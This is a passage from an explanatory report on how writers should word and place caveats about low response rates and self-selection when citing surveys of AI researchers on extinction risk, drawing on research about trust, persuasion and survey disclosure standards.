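| Random selection | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.15 | +0.14 | +0.11 (borderline) |

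Participants relied mainly on the number of respondents, which is a poor guide to nonresponse bias. For a share near one half, going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen respondents reduces the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 1, but a larger sample does not correct for self-selection. American participants trusted the larger survey almost half a point more. Comparing several descriptions might have drawn people's attention to the numbers, but the American results were similar when Stefkovics and Kmetty used only the first description each person saw.

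This matters for AI surveys because their organisers and users advertise the number of respondents. The published paper on the 2023 ESPAI is titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the title of AI Impacts' report on the next round includes 1,580. Judged by number of respondents, the UCL survey would look the most trustworthy, despite its 4% response rate. A caveat such as "2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those invited" combines a number that probably raises trust with one that may lower it, and these experiments don't show which would have the larger effect.

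Readers may still respond to the words "not representative", even though "representative" had a weak effect. No participant read that a survey was unrepresentative, and Stefkovics and Kmetty acknowledge that some may have assumed it was representative when the description didn't say. That possibility fits the COVID-19 trials, where reporting poor quality had more effect than confirming good quality, which changed little.

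### Participation rates

Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys to Study how Survey Methods*, analysed three experiments that varied a poll's participation rate. In 1997 and 2000, interviewers phoned 2,098 people in Ohio and described a hypothetical poll on school vouchers, a handgun ban or the abolition of the state lottery. The share of sampled people described as taking part was 80% or 20% in the voucher poll, 70% or 30% in the handgun poll, and 55% or 45% in the lottery poll. The interviewers also varied the result, the sample size, the sponsor and, in some of the polls, the way of choosing participants and the polling organisation.

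Participants then said how accurate they thought the poll was and whether elected officials should consider it. Holbrook and colleagues combined the five features of the method into an index of overall quality. Across the whole sample, this index had no significant effect on either answer, but agreement with the poll's result affected both. People whose own opinion matched the result rated the poll's accuracy 0.04 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and their odds of saying that officials should consider it were about 1.5 times as high.

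These results don't show that readers are indifferent to response rates. The main results don separate the participation rate from the other features, so indifference to the sponsor or the sample size could hide a reaction to the participation rate. The difference between 45% and 55% in the lottery poll was too small to provoke much reaction. Even the lowest rate tested, 20%, is higher than any ESPAI rate from 2022 onwards.

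Some evidence suggests that describing a survey's methods can reduce trust in its findings. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Johnson and colleagues in which a national sample of American adults trusted a survey's findings less when the description included several details of its method. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the details had drawn attention to the survey's limitations.

### Polls with unwelcome results

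In the Ohio experiments, participants' own opinions had a clearer effect than methods, and other researchers have found the same. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, people's tendency to accept information that fits their views and find fault with information that doesn't.

In *Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion Polls*, Kuru, Pasek and Traugott (2017) gave 1,211 American adults reports of polls about gun control and abortion and measured how credible they found the polls. They varied which side had the majority, whether the report came from Fox News or MSNBC, and whether it described the method extensively or not at all. Participants' existing attitudes had the strongest influence on credibility. The news outlet had no significant effect, and the results for information about the method were mixed. Participants who knew the most about politics discounted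 unwelcome results the most. In two further studies, summarised by Stefkovics and Kmetty, Madson and Hillygus (2020) found that people considered polls more credible when the majority shared their view, both on policy and on candidates' chances.

The size of this bias varies widely. Among the Americans who read about immigration in Stefkovics and Kmetty's experiment, those who strongly agreed with the result trusted it 1.4 points more on the 7-point scale than the others did. A hundredfold increase in sample size raised their trust by less than that, and the effect in Ohio was only 0.04. Holbrook and colleagues argue that greater political polarisation would produce stronger results today.

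Some of this may be reasonable. Someone with good reason to think that few AI researchers are worried should be more suspicious of a survey that finds half of them are, just as a doctor repeats a test that gives a surprising result. The poll experiments can't distinguish reasonable suspicion from wishful thinking.

They also leave open whether a caveat reduces trust more among readers who dislike the result. Lower trust in unwelcome polls could mean that these readers start from a lower level and react to a caveat like everyone else. The Ohio data contain some evidence of a stronger reaction. Among people with at least a four-year degree who disagreed with the result and heard it before the method, perceived accuracy was 0.33 higher (out of 1) for a poll with the best possible methods than for one with the worst. Among graduates who agreed with the result or heard the method first, the difference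 was not significant.

Holbrook and colleagues explain this by saying that people examine a survey's methods only when they are able and motivated to, and that disagreeing with the result motivates them. The explanation is plausible, but the group that showed the effect had only 133 people. The theory also doesn't predict another of their results, that graduates who agreed with the poll and heard the method first were more likely to want officials to consider the poll when its methods were better.

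### Readers who are worried about AI and readers who are not

A reader who already fears AI will probably find the ESPAI's extinction figures more credible than one who thinks the danger is hype, with or without a caveat. The caveat's effect on each reader is harder to predict because two lines of evidence conflict. If people look for faults in unwelcome results, dismissive readers will treat a low response rate as a strong reason to doubt the figures. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues found that stating uncertainty raised trust in evidence that contradicted people's beliefs and lowered trust in evidence that did not.

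| Reader | Trust without a caveat | Effect of a caveat if readers look for faults in unwelcome results | Effect of a caveat if it follows Dries and colleagues' pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried about AI | Higher | Little change | Falls |
| Already dismissive of the risk | Lower | Falls, especially among educated readers | Rises |

The two patterns may both be real, because the experiments made different comparisons. All the participants in the Ohio experiment heard about the poll's methods, which were either good or bad. Dries and colleagues compared a message that admitted uncertainty with one that didn't. A sceptic may trust a survey with a 15% response rate less than one with a 60% rate, and still prefer a writer who reports the 15% to one who says nothing. Dries and colleagues' comparison is therefore closer to the decision whether to add a caveat, although their messages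 were about scientific evidence, not about who had answered a survey.

Readers who already distrust a survey may also have little trust to lose. In Stefkovics and Kmetty's American sample, left-leaning participants rated an immigration survey sponsored by Fox News below 2 on a scale that starts at 1, while right-leaning participants rated it nearly 3.5.

Both predictions reverse when a survey's result is reassuring. If readers look for faults in unwelcome figures, those who fear AI should focus on the UCL survey's 4% response rate, and those who dismiss the risk should overlook it. Writers can check for this bias in themselves by asking whether they would have thought the response rate worth mentioning if the result had been the opposite.

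The numbers from the poll experiments may not hold for surveys of AI experts. Those polls covered the opinions of ordinary citizens, which readers can compare with the opinions of people they know, but few readers know any AI researchers. Readers might therefore rely more on clues about the method, or be more willing to defer to the experts. Views about AI may also be less settled than views about immigration or guns, in which case motivated reasoning would matter less.

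The organisers' reputation can also affect how readers judge a survey. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Presser and colleagues in which naming a sponsor with a position on the issue reduced a poll's credibility in four of six cases. Readers who think AI Impacts wants to raise the alarm may likewise find its surveys less credible before they get to the response rate.

### Weak samples and divided experts

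A caveat about who answered can also sound like a report that experts disagree, and reviewers have found that the latter is more damaging. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted the uncertainty in them into four types:

- *Deficient uncertainty* is a known gap in knowledge, such as a question that nobody has studied.
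- *Technical uncertainty* is a numerical range, a probability or a measurement error.
- *Consensus uncertainty* is disagreement among experts or conflict between findings.
- *Scientific uncertainty* is the possibility, present in all science, that later discoveries will change the picture.

Consensus uncertainty never had a positive effect and accounted for most of the negative effects, such as lower credibility or weaker belief. Technical uncertainty had only positive or null effects.

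Gustafson and Rice classified results as positive, negative or null, so an effect too small for individual experiments to detect would count as null. Guo and colleagues later avoided this problem by pooling effect sizes in a meta-analysis. They found a small negative effect for consensus uncertainty (−0.12 standard deviations). Epistemic uncertainty, roughly gaps in what scientists know, slightly raised credibility (+0.09) and had no significant effect on attitudes.

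A self-selection caveat can fit either the deficient or the consensus type. "Only 15% of the researchers answered, and nobody knows what the others think" is the deficient type, because it describes a gap in knowledge. "Only 15% answered, and researchers who think the danger is exaggerated may have ignored the survey" is the consensus type, because it describes disagreement among experts. The reviewers' evidence suggests that the second version would reduce credibility more, but it also makes clearer why the response rate matters. Some readers may interpret the first version as the second, by assuming that the 85% who didn't answer are unconcerned.

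Whether evidence is called weak because experts disagree or because data are lacking may make little difference to readers' trust. The reviewers compared experiments on different subjects with different messages, so something other than the type of uncertainty could explain the pattern they found. Schneider and colleagues compared the two explanations directly by randomly assigning people to read one or the other about the evidence on COVID-19 deaths. Trust fell by nearly the same amount in both cases.

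An ESPAI figure also shows disagreement even without a caveat. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which implies that the other 52% gave it less. A reader who notices this already knows that AI researchers are divided, and a caveat about nonrespondents may not add much. The division is easier to miss in a headline that says only that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk, so a caveat that mentions unconcerned researchers could surprise its readers more.

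## Whether a caveat protects the message against later criticism

The experiments on ranges, quality labels and poll methods mostly measured trust once, soon after people had read a figure. A caveat may also matter later, when a reader encounters criticism of the survey. Suppose two people read that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe. The first also reads that only one in ten of the invited researchers responded. The second learns this a week later from a critic who calls the survey worthless and asks why the writer left it out. Both now know the response rate, but the second has an extra reason to distrust the writer, who seems to have hidden it.

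### What a single measurement misses

Testing whether a caveat protects a message against later criticism takes four groups of readers. Two groups read the message with the caveat and two read it without, and then one group of each kind reads the criticism. An experiment that measures trust only once has just the two groups that never read the criticism, so it can show how much the caveat lowers trust at first, but not whether it protects trust later.

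Lumsdaine and Janis published an experiment with all four groups in 1953. High-school students heard a recorded radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to make large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only the supporting arguments, and the other also discussed opposing arguments. A week later, half of each group heard a second programme arguing the opposite. The table shows the net share of students who moved towards the first programme's view.

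| Version of the first programme | No opposing programme | Opposing programme a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments only | 64% | 2% |
| Arguments on both sides | 69% | 61% |

The one-sided and two-sided versions worked about equally well without the opposing programme, but with it the one-sided version lost nearly all its effect, while the two-sided version lost little.

However, the students heard arguments about Soviet industry, not about the quality of a sample. The result also doesn't show that the message was accurate. The forecast looked much less safe after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so a message can hold up against criticism even when the criticism is right.

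### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Persuasion researchers call a message *one-sided* if it ignores objections and *two-sided* if it raises them. A two-sided message is *refutational* if it answers the objections and *nonrefutational* if it doesn't. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of these messages. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies (a correlation of 0.08, or about +0.16 standard deviations). Nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones across 65 studies (−0.05, or about −0.10 standard deviations).

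Both averages are small, and individual results vary widely. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, without separating the two forms. The average correlation was −0.002, as one would expect if a small gain and a small loss cancelled out. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from −0.28 to 0.27.

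The 0.13 gap between refutational and nonrefutational messages explains only part of that spread. If results in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, roughly a quarter of refutational messages would persuade less than their one-sided versions, and about a third of nonrefutational messages would persuade more. Refutation is more persuasive on average, but a writer can't rely on it in a particular article.

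A caveat can make a source more credible but its message less persuasive. Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that two-sided messages made the source seem more credible in advertising, where people expect to hear only the good points. A reader may likewise think better of a campaigner who volunteers a low response rate, but be less convinced that AI researchers are alarmed.

For the 2024 ESPAI, "only 10% responded" is a nonrefutational caveat on its own. It gives readers a reason to doubt the 51% figure but doesn't help them judge how strong that reason is. The caveat becomes refutational if the writer adds what AI Impacts found when it checked for bias, such as that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample. The writer would have to name the year, because that check comes from the 2023 survey, when the response rate was 15%.

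The checks don't rule out self-selection, however. If concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer as unconcerned ones, the true share would be 41%. An honest answer therefore concedes part of the objection, and falls between the two forms in O'Keefe's meta-analysis. Claiming that the checks rule out self-selection would make the message more clearly refutational, but the claim would be false.

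### Disclosing a fault before an opponent does

Trial lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal damaging evidence about their own side first. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reports two experiments on the tactic. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. In one version, the damaging evidence about the defendant never came up. In another, the prosecutor introduced it, and in the third, the defence attorney introduced it and the prosecutor then repeated it. In the second experiment, 148 students heard a negligence trial in which either the opposing attorney or the witness revealed the damaging evidence about that witness.

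In both mock trials run by Williams and colleagues, disclosing the damaging evidence first reduced the harm it did, apparently because it made the disclosing side more credible. The assault trial resembles citing a survey, because the jurors heard the evidence again from an opponent, as readers may hear a caveat again from a critic.

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic worked on mock jurors even when the disclosing side did not play the evidence down. This seems to conflict with O'Keefe's result that an unanswered objection weakens a message, but O'Keefe's studies compared mentioning an objection with omitting it, while the courtroom studies mainly compared disclosing a fault with having an opponent expose it. A message with an unanswered caveat can therefore be less persuasive than one with no caveat, but more persuasive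 than one whose fault a critic exposes.

Companies also have to choose whether to disclose a problem before others expose it. The blogger Dissent (2016) reports in *Companies Fare Worse When the Press Exposes Their Problems Before They Do* that Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere found critical reports did less damage if the organisation had already disclosed the problem. *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* describes an experiment in which organisations that disclosed a crisis themselves could give only objective information, while those exposed by others needed to add a further response to protect their reputation.

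The best evidence on how much it helps to disclose one's own fault comes from Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*. They pooled only their own six experiments, not the whole literature, but included those whose individual results were weak. The 1,573 participants, students in Canada and Spain, read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient, and learned of it either from him or from someone else. When he disclosed it himself, participants rated him as more trustworthy (a correlation of 0.13), more credible (0.09) and more expert (0.08).

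Some participants also read how he had discovered the problem or why he had decided to reveal it. Either explanation raised trustworthiness further. In the experiment the paper describes in detail, with 201 Canadian students, average trustworthiness on a 9-point scale was 3.76 when a committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when the politician did. It was 5.73 when he added that his team had found it through an extensive investigation. (The paper prints 0.13 for the pooled gain from each explanation too, but the test statistics are only half as large as for disclosure itself, so the correct figure is probably about 0.07.)

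Survey organisers can offer a similar explanation by describing how they checked for nonresponse bias. But every participant in these six experiments learned of the misconduct, so the results show only that disclosing it is better than having it exposed. They don't show whether disclosure is better than staying silent when nobody finds out. A low response rate is also a limitation rather than misconduct. Because AI Impacts already publishes its response rates, a critic could only accuse the person quoting the survey of leaving them out.

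Candour also works less well on suspicious readers. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), disclosing first helped when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Dolnik and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared when the opposing attorney pointed out the tactic to jurors. Campaign groups face both problems, because their readers know they want to persuade and a critic can describe their caveat as a mere show of honesty.

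A source with a poor reputation may gain more from disclosure, though. *Softening the blow* (2013) reports that disclosure made no difference to consumers' reactions when the company already had a good reputation. It helped only the other companies, by making them seem more trustworthy. By analogy, readers who already trust AI Impacts may not care who mentions the response rate first, while readers who suspect it of alarmism might, provided they don't take the disclosure itself for a tactic.

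### Scientists who state the limits of their own work

News reports usually leave out the caveats in scientific papers. Jensen (2007), in *Simplifying Science*, asked whether this affects the credibility of scientists and journalists. In his experiment on the question, published in 2008, 601 people read news stories about cancer research. Some stories left out the study's limitations, while others attributed them either to the scientists who had done the research or to scientists with no connection to it.

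Readers found both scientists and journalists more trustworthy when the story included limitations, and when the scientists responsible for the research stated them. The second result is the closest finding in science news to the courtroom comparison. It suggests that "the organisers acknowledge that most of those invited didn't answer" would damage trust less than the same fact stated by an outside critic.

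Jensen's result is more favourable to caveats than most. Dries, Schneider and colleagues reviewed 28 experiments and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, so one positive result is weak grounds for telling writers that caveats will increase trust. A follow-up doesn't settle the matter because it measured other outcomes. In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues gave 1,082 people one of four news stories and found that those who read about limitations were less fatalistic about cancer.

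The 2008 experiment also didn't include a critic's response after the story, so it shows who should state a limitation but not whether stating it protects anyone from later criticism.

### The 97% figure on climate change

The best-known dispute over a survey of scientists concerns a climate survey, Doran and Zimmerman (2009), which invited 10,257 earth scientists to respond online and received 3,146 responses (31%). When asked whether human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures, 82% said yes. Among the specialists who published mostly on climate change, 75 of the 77 who answered the question said yes, which is the source of the 97% figure.

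Critics objected that a claim about the world's climate scientists rested on 77 people out of more than 10,000. The claim that only 3% of researchers answered the ESPAI's extinction question uses similar arithmetic and has a similar flaw. Most of the difference between 10,257 and 77 arose because Doran and Zimmerman invited earth scientists of every kind and then picked out the ones who knew most about the subject, not because people chose not to answer.

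The critics were still partly right. AI Impacts assigned its question versions at random, while Doran and Zimmerman chose their subgroup using a definition of expertise that others may dispute. Nobody knows how many of the 10,257 would have met that definition, so the specialists' response rate can't be calculated. Even if the specialists were a random sample, 77 answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 99%.

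Self-selection is a weaker objection to this result than to the ESPAI's, because the specialists who responded were nearly unanimous. If specialists who would say yes had been three times as likely to respond as those who would say no, the true share of yes answers would still be 93%. The same ratio would reduce the ESPAI's 51% to 26%. The ratio would have to be about 37 for the specialists to be evenly split.

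Doran and Zimmerman had published all these counts, but most people who repeated the 97% left them out, so the critics could present the counts as a discovery. The caveats in the original paper did little to protect people who quoted the figure without them.

Better answers to the critics came from studies that didn't depend on scientists answering a survey:

- Oreskes (2004) read the abstracts of 928 papers on climate change and found none that rejected the consensus.
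- Anderegg and colleagues (2010) used publication records and public statements, and found that 97% to 98% of the most actively publishing climate researchers accepted human-caused warming.
- Cook and colleagues (2013) rated 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest endorsed a human cause.

Each method has its own weakness. People who sign public statements are self-selected, and abstracts that take no position are hard to interpret. But a scientist who deletes survey invitations still publishes papers, so nonresponse can't explain why the reviews of abstracts agree with the survey. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers. Only 14% of those they emailed replied, yet the result was again 97%. A low response rate is much less worrying when other methods produce the same result.

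Surveys of AI researchers don't have support of this kind. The four rounds of the ESPAI broadly agree, but AI Impacts ran them all by email with similar questions, so they could share a bias. Zhang and colleagues' survey used a similar method and got a lower median, and the UCL survey asked a different question. Public letters and interviews show that some prominent researchers are worried, but not what share of the field they represent.

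Reading abstracts would help less than it did for climate change, because papers on machine learning rarely state a probability of human extinction. A smaller survey that paid respondents more, as lilly proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum, would be a more useful check, but it would still show only what researchers believe. Climate scientists also have measurements that bear on the cause of warming, while the ESPAI's respondents could give only personal estimates.

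### Warning readers before an attack

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested whether a warning could protect the climate consensus from misinformation. They asked 2,167 Americans what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, showed them one or more messages, and asked again. The misinformation was the Oregon Petition, a real document purportedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists who reject the consensus.

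Some participants read a general warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement among scientists. Others read a detailed warning that added specific faults of the petition, such as fake signatures and the tiny share of signatories with a background in climate science. Both warnings came after the message about the 97% and before the petition.

| Messages, in order | Change in perceived consensus (percentage points) |
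|---|---|
| 97% consensus | +19.7 |
| Petition | −9.0 |
| 97% consensus, petition | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 97% consensus, general warning, petition | +6.5 |
| 97% consensus, detailed warning, petition | +12.7 |

Without a warning, the petition cancelled the effect of the consensus message. The general warning preserved about a third of that effect, and the detailed warning preserved about two-thirds. This fits O'Keefe's finding that answering an objection works better than only mentioning it.

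Williams and Bond (2020) found a protective effect in a preregistered replication, but Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2022) failed to reproduce it in Germany. This may be because an American petition means less to German readers or because the original effect was unusually large. The 2017 experiment measured beliefs within a single session, so it can't show how much protection remains when readers encounter the criticism months later.

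The comparison with AI surveys is also limited because the detailed warning exposed a misleading petition, whereas a critic who says that 90% of the invited researchers didn't answer the 2024 ESPAI is right. Warning readers to expect "misleading attacks" on the response rate would protect their belief in the 51% by teaching them to dismiss a sound objection. A warning is easier to justify against a false claim, such as that a question received few answers because researchers refused to discuss extinction.

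### Readers who would never have heard the criticism

A later criticism reaches only some of the people who would have read a caveat in the article itself. The correction to Tegmark's article appeared on an online forum, and most of Time's readers probably never saw it. From an advocate's point of view, including the response rate would have told all of those readers about a weakness in the survey in order to prepare the few who would later see it criticized.

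The trade-off depends on four quantities. Let c be the trust a caveat costs immediately and p the share of readers who later meet the criticism. Let D be the trust that criticism costs a reader who had no caveat, and d what it costs a reader who had one. Leaving the caveat out costs p × D on average, and including it costs c + p × d. Provided that D is larger than d, including it preserves more trust if

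p > c / (D − d)

Suppose the caveat lowers persuasion by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, and later criticism lowers it by 0.8 points for unprepared readers and 0.4 for prepared ones. The caveat then leaves readers more persuaded on average if more than half of them will meet the criticism. If the caveat lowers persuasion by only 0.1 points, more than a quarter is enough. These numbers are invented, because no one has measured the effect of later criticism on either group for a survey of AI researchers. In the 1953 experiment, discussing the other side left initial persuasion unchanged or slightly raised it, so it would have been worthwhile however few students heard the opposing programme.

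The share of readers who see the criticism varies by publication. It is probably high for a post with open comments or testimony that opponents will examine, and low for a leaflet. It has probably risen since September 2026, when people began arguing publicly about the extinction figures.

This calculation covers only trust, however. If the aim is for readers to have accurate confidence in the survey, those who never meet a critic need the caveat most, because nobody else will correct them. The objection that a caveat spreads word of a weakness is stronger when the criticism is false. Telling readers that only 3% answered the extinction question may leave some of them believing it, even if the message then explains why it is wrong.

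## Wording and placing the caveat

A caveat may have to fit into a headline of a dozen words or may have a whole footnote to itself. The 2024 ESPAI result, that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, is a good one to practise on because the information for every part of the caveat is public. A full caveat takes five steps:

1. Attribute the figure to the people who answered.
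2. Name the people the organisers invited, and say when.
3. Give the number who answered the question and the survey's response rate.
4. Say which way self-selection might have moved the figure.
5. Say what the organisers checked, and what their checks couldn't show.

Whether readers can tell the people who answered from the people who were invited depends mostly on the verb. "Answered" and "replied" can only refer to people who took part, while "surveyed", "asked" and "questioned" can also refer to everyone on the mailing list. Gizmodo wrote that the 2023 survey "asked 2,778 scientists", TIME that over 2,700 researchers "were asked questions", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses the same verb with the same number. AI Impacts had asked about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 answered. Readers of any of the three could reasonably conclude that everyone who was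 asked replied.

In the second step, "researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023" is clumsy but more accurate than "AI experts", which includes company engineers and policy specialists who were not invited to answer. The date of the survey responses, December 2024, also belongs in this step.

The two numbers in the third step need separate clauses. About 10% of those invited responded to the survey, and 1,489 people answered the extinction questions. Writing "1,489 of the 19,874 invited" could lead readers to calculate a response rate of 7.5%, which is too low.

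The direction of the bias in the fourth step is disputed, but most of the known cases in which people's views affected whether they took part, such as critics refusing to, would make the result too alarming. A writer who has room to mention only one direction should therefore say that the figure may be too high.

For the fifth step, the most useful check is one that concerns opinions, such as the 5% median among respondents who had thought little about the subject. The writer has to say that this check comes from the 2023 round and doesn't rule out a mild bias. Judging by O'Keefe's meta-analysis, partly answering the objection should also reduce persuasion less than leaving it unanswered.

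### When there isn't room for all five

A shortened sentence should still attribute the result to respondents. Without the two words "who answered," the claim also covers thousands of people whose views nobody collected.

The response rate comes next. If only one number fits, it should be the response rate, though writers usually give the number of respondents instead. "A survey of 1,489 researchers" makes the result sound more reliable than it is.

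The population and the date come next and can share a phrase, such as "authors at leading AI venues, in late 2024". If space is short, the last two steps, the likely direction of bias and the check for it, should be cut first, and cut together. Giving the direction without the check leaves readers with an unanswered objection, and giving the check without the response rate reassures them about a problem they haven't heard of. If both are cut, a few words on what the response rate means, such as "so we can't be sure the rest agree", help readers more than another number would.

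A writer with limited space may have to choose between describing the outcome in full and including the sampling caveat. Shortening "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction" may mislead readers more than omitting the response rate would, because Grace sees some evidence that respondents assigned only a small part of their probability to literal extinction.

A writer with no room for a caveat can make a weaker claim instead. About 760 people (51% of 1,489) gave at least a 10% chance, so "more than 700 AI researchers put the risk at 10% or higher" is true whatever the nonrespondents think. That count is enough for one purpose of the survey, which Grace describes in AI Impacts' FAQ: people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the answers disprove this. The count supports saying that many researchers are worried,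 but not that half are. Organisers can also raise such a count by sending more invitations, and readers may not realise how large the field is.

### Four versions of the 2024 result

A headline can hold the attribution and the outcome, though not comfortably:

> Half of AI researchers who answered survey put risk of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more

This wording omits the response rate, the date, the population invited, the direction of any bias and the checks. "Who answered" implies that some people didn't, but readers can't tell whether a tenth or nine-tenths of them didn't. An editor who wants something shorter will be tempted to cut those two words, but could instead write "Many AI researchers put the risk of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more", which remains true under any plausible amount of self-selection.

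In a speech or an interview, one sentence has to do the work:

> In a late 2024 survey, about half of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, but nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, so we can't be sure they agree.

The sentence gives the share who didn't reply because the response rate and the probability are both 10%, and listeners who hear "one in ten" twice are likely to mix them up. It leaves out the number of answers, the venues, the direction and the checks. "Something comparably bad" also hides that the outcome includes futures in which people survive but have no power.

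A newspaper paragraph has room for all five steps:

> Just over half (51%) of the AI researchers who answered the question in a December 2024 survey put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. The research project AI Impacts had emailed nearly 20,000 addresses of people who published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about one in ten replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true share is lower. In the previous year's survey, people who had thought little about the subject gave the same typical answer as everyone else. This suggests that the results don't come from a few committed campaigners, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias.

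This version leaves out the 1,489 answers, the removal of people invited by mistake, and the probable shortage of staff from frontier companies. It also gives no idea of how far the respondents disagreed. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a writer with one more line could add that at least a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less. (Hanania attributes the answers to "researchers" and concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which also generalises from the people who replied.)

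The footnote to a report can carry the counts:

> AI Impacts ran the 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or JMLR. It received 2,052 responses (10.3%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The 51% is the share who gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", based on 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. The 95% margin of error is 2.5 percentage points and doesn't cover nonresponse bias. The share among everyone invited would be 61% if these researchers were two-thirds as likely to respond as the others, and 41% if they were one and a half times as likely. Both ratios are assumptions. Checks on the 2023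 round compared the characteristics of respondents and nonrespondents but not their opinions. The counts come from Portfolio's report on the survey.

A footnote can give nearly all the detail about the response rate and sampling, but most readers won't see it, so the sentence it supports still needs the phrase "of the researchers who answered".

### What a full report should disclose

A report that relies heavily on a survey needs more than a footnote, and the disclosure rules of the professional body AAPOR are a sensible minimum. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists twelve things researchers should publish with their results. They include who paid for and conducted the survey, the exact question wording and anything before it that could influence the answers, the population, the recruitment method and any payments, the dates, the number of completed interviews, the weighting,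 the exclusions, and a general statement of limitations.

AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) doesn't require researchers to publish the response rate with their results. It gives them 30 days after a request to supply the counts from which others can calculate it. A survey team can therefore comply on the day of publication by giving the number of respondents, a margin of error and a remark that all surveys have limitations, without telling readers that 90% of the people invited didn't answer. A report on a survey of AI researchers should also give the response rate and the counts behind it.

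Two other rules in the AAPOR code apply to citing a survey. Researchers should generalize to a wider population only as far as the sampling frame and methods warrant, and they should accurately describe the methodology of other people's research when they cite it. AAPOR wrote these rules for survey researchers, so journalists and campaigners don't have to follow them. But by this standard, anyone who writes "half of AI researchers" should either justify generalizing from the survey's respondents or change the wording.

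Portfolio's account of the 2024 survey covers the population, the sampling frame, the dates, the counts and the exclusions. It doesn't mention payments, weighting or funders, so anyone writing a full report would have to get those from the survey paper.

When a sample doesn't come from a known list, AAPOR asks researchers to say so, to explain how this may affect their conclusions, and to leave out any measure of precision unless they can describe and justify the model behind it. This applies to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose 272 experts came from a database, other participants' nominations, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Only 163 of them came through the database and other participants' nominations, the two channels with a known response rate, which seems to leave about 109 with no response rate. The 20% response rate therefore applies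 only to those two channels, not to the whole panel, and an accurate caveat would be "20% responded in the two channels the researchers could track."

### Where the caveat goes

AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, a Q&A page written for the 2021 edition of the code, allows a short summary to refer readers to a full report for the method. Under the 2026 code, researchers should make a reasonable effort to spare readers a search through several sources or links. A writer can satisfy both by putting the attribution and response rate in the same sentence as the figure and linking directly to the other details.

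The paper on the 2023 ESPAI shows how hard it can be to word and place the caveat, even for organisers who have checked for bias. The abstract of the January 2024 preprint opens by calling the survey the largest of its kind and gives the number of respondents as 2,778, but it doesn't give a response rate or mention bias. The abstract of the 2025 journal version is better. It gives the month of the survey, drops the claim about size, and introduces the extinction figures with "depending on how we asked". It also rounds 37.8% and 51.4% to 38% and 51%, which suits the quality of the data, and adds that the organisers took significant steps to minimise and evaluate bias and that most groups responded at similar rates.

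But the abstract still doesn't give the response rate. Someone who reads that most groups responded "at similar rates" could imagine a rate of 80%, when the overall rate was 15%. Readers therefore get the answer to an objection without the fact that prompts it. Writing "2,778 researchers (15% of those we could contact)" would have fixed this with six extra words.

The Effective Altruism Forum commenter lilly complained in 2024 that the preprint didn't give its response rate until around page 20. In lilly's field, researchers normally give it near the start, if not in the abstract. lilly called this a minor point, but the placement may have affected how the results spread. Gizmodo's article quotes a caveat from the first page of the preprint's introduction, that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", but doesn't mention the response rate. One case can't show that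 the placement made the difference, though it would be easy to change. Grace thinks people misunderstood the survey partly because AI Impacts had described its method too briefly, particularly in the 2022 post.

Pew Research Center (2025) does this better in its report comparing the American public's views on AI with those of experts. A box on the second page, headed "How we did this", gives the number of adults surveyed and the dates.

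### How published articles handled it

The table compares five pieces on whether they attribute the result to respondents and whether they give the response rate, the date and the question. The first four cite the ESPAI, and the last covers the Cybernews survey of October 2026.

| Source | Whose views | Response rate | Date of the survey | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
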